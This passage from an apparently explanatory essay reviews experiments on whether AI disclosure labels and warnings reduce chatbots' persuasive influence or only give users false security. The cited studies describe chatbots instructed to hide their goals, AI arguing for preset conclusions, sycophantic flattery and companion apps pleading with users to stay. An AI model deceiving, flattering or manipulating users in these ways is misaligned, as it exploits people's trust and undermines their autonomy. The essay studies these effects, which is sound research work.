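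Later experiments on conflicts of interest disagree about whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it tends to work in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The disclosure that halved the political chatbot's influence was similarly blunt, since it quoted the chatbot's instruction to hide its goal. A company writing its own disclosure would probably choose gentler words, which might work less well.

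### Whether people notice an AI's influence

Some research on shopping suggests that people underestimate how much AI affects them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading the other. The changes between ratings measured each source's influence. The AI summary had more influence than the reviews in about 27% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%.

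However, people can find one source more helpful while knowing that another influenced them more. A shopper might know that a damning summary put her off a camera and still think the reviews told her more about it. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. They suggest showing people afterwards which source had actually influenced them, as Sagarin and his colleagues did when they showed people that a fake expert had fooled them.

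In another experiment, people did notice the influence, but it worked anyway. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. For some participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances while recommending the same ranking on the same evidence. Of these participants, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. Those who heard tailored arguments recognised the tailoring and said that the AI had influenced them more, although they didn't rate it as more trustworthy or correct.

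These people weren't under an illusion, at least afterwards. But the researchers had chosen stocks that were about equally good, so participants had little reason to resist, as with many defaults. To resist a plea at bedtime, Ruth would also have to recognise its influence before deciding whether to stay. People can often explain the next morning why they stayed up late, even if they didn't recognise the reason at the time.

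Warnings can reduce both how much an AI influences people and how much they feel influenced. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who had read that ChatGPT favoured the party they opposed were less persuaded by it. They also rated it about a third of a standard deviation less persuasive. The two measures use different scales, so we can't tell whether people felt more resistant than they had become, but their ratings moved in the same direction as the actual effect.

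How much people think they know about AI may be a poor guide to how they respond to it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, playing the role of a language model made people harder to persuade, but changes in their self-reported knowledge of AI or their trust in it didn't explain this. A high score on a quiz about chatbots might therefore raise someone's confidence without showing much about how they would respond to one.

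### Less trust with the same influence

If a label makes people trust a source less, they may assume the source also influences them less. In the summer of 2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The article looked like a page from the BBC's website. For half the participants, it ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

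The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in the policy. It made no clear difference to how likely they were to support the policy or how worried they were about misinformation in general.

This fits the idea of false security but is fairly weak evidence for it. The researchers didn't ask people whether the label made them feel protected. They also had no group that read nothing, so they couldn't measure how much the article changed people's minds. If it changed very few, the label had almost no influence to reduce. Many people already have settled views about government payments, which one article may not shift.

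Labels may also reduce trust less as people become more familiar with AI. The label lowered accuracy ratings less among participants who first read a short explanation of generative AI. Companion users know far more about chatbots than most British adults did in 2024, so a label may do even less to make them sceptical.

In the warning-label trial, warnings about sycophancy made the chatbot seem slightly less trustworthy and objective. Yet people felt just as understood and cared for, and they weren't clearly more willing to make amends in their dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood.

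The trial could have missed a small benefit. The researchers decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and their results are compatible with the sycophancy warnings reducing people's belief that they were right by up to about 0.2. The trial measured trust in the chatbot rather than people's confidence that they could resist it. Someone who reads that a chatbot flatters people may trust it less and feel more exposed to it, rather than falsely secure.

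Some warnings seem to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which 3,208 people discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their views. Some first read a general warning that language models can sound confident and persuasive but aren't always accurate or balanced. The warning made people less susceptible to the chatbot's arguments, so anyone who felt safer after reading it would have been partly right.

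### Labels that change nothing

A plain notice that a chatbot is an AI may not make people feel safer. In the warning-label trial, a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI didn't change how people saw it or how much it influenced them. The identity notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also didn't change people's opinions or their sense of being manipulated. For notices like New York's, these results fit the last row of the invented table better than the row for false security.

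They don't answer this question, because people can judge a chatbot to be no more or less manipulative and still feel better able to handle it.

Ruth's confidence may come from having always known that the app is artificial rather than from any notice. She confides in it partly because she thinks a machine won't judge her. She may be right, but not being judged doesn't make her any safer from the app's influence, and she could easily confuse the two. To test whether knowing that a companion is artificial makes people overconfident, researchers would have to compare people who know this with people who think it is human.

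An experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared the benefit people expected from an AI companion with the benefit they reported. Participants predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel, on a scale from 0 to 100, after spending 15 minutes in one of several ways, and then reported how they felt afterward. The 54 people who knew they would be talking to an AI companion predicted an average of 44 and reported an average of 34, so the companion helped them more than they had expected.

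The results give no sign that knowing about the AI caused this error. The 32 people who talked to the same kind of chatbot and believed it was human made a slightly larger one, predicting a loneliness score of 38 and reporting 26. People who spent the time on YouTube also felt less lonely than they had predicted, by about 8 points. Only those who talked to a real person or did nothing predicted their feelings fairly accurately. However, these groups were small, and the researchers had to exclude most of the people they tried to deceive, because 63% realised they were talking to a chatbot. People who underestimate how much an AI companion will cheer them up may also underestimate how hard it will be to leave, but nobody measured that.

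No published study appears to have measured both how well companion users think they can resist their companion and how well they actually resist it. The claim that disclosure gives them false security is plausible but unproved. Researchers could test it partly by watching what users do, since people may not know how safe they feel until they have to choose. They could show half of a companion's users a notice that it is artificial, then let everyone turn off its pleas to stay. If the notice made users less likely to turn the pleas off, and those who left them on stayed up just as late as similar users who saw no notice, then the notice would have given them false security.
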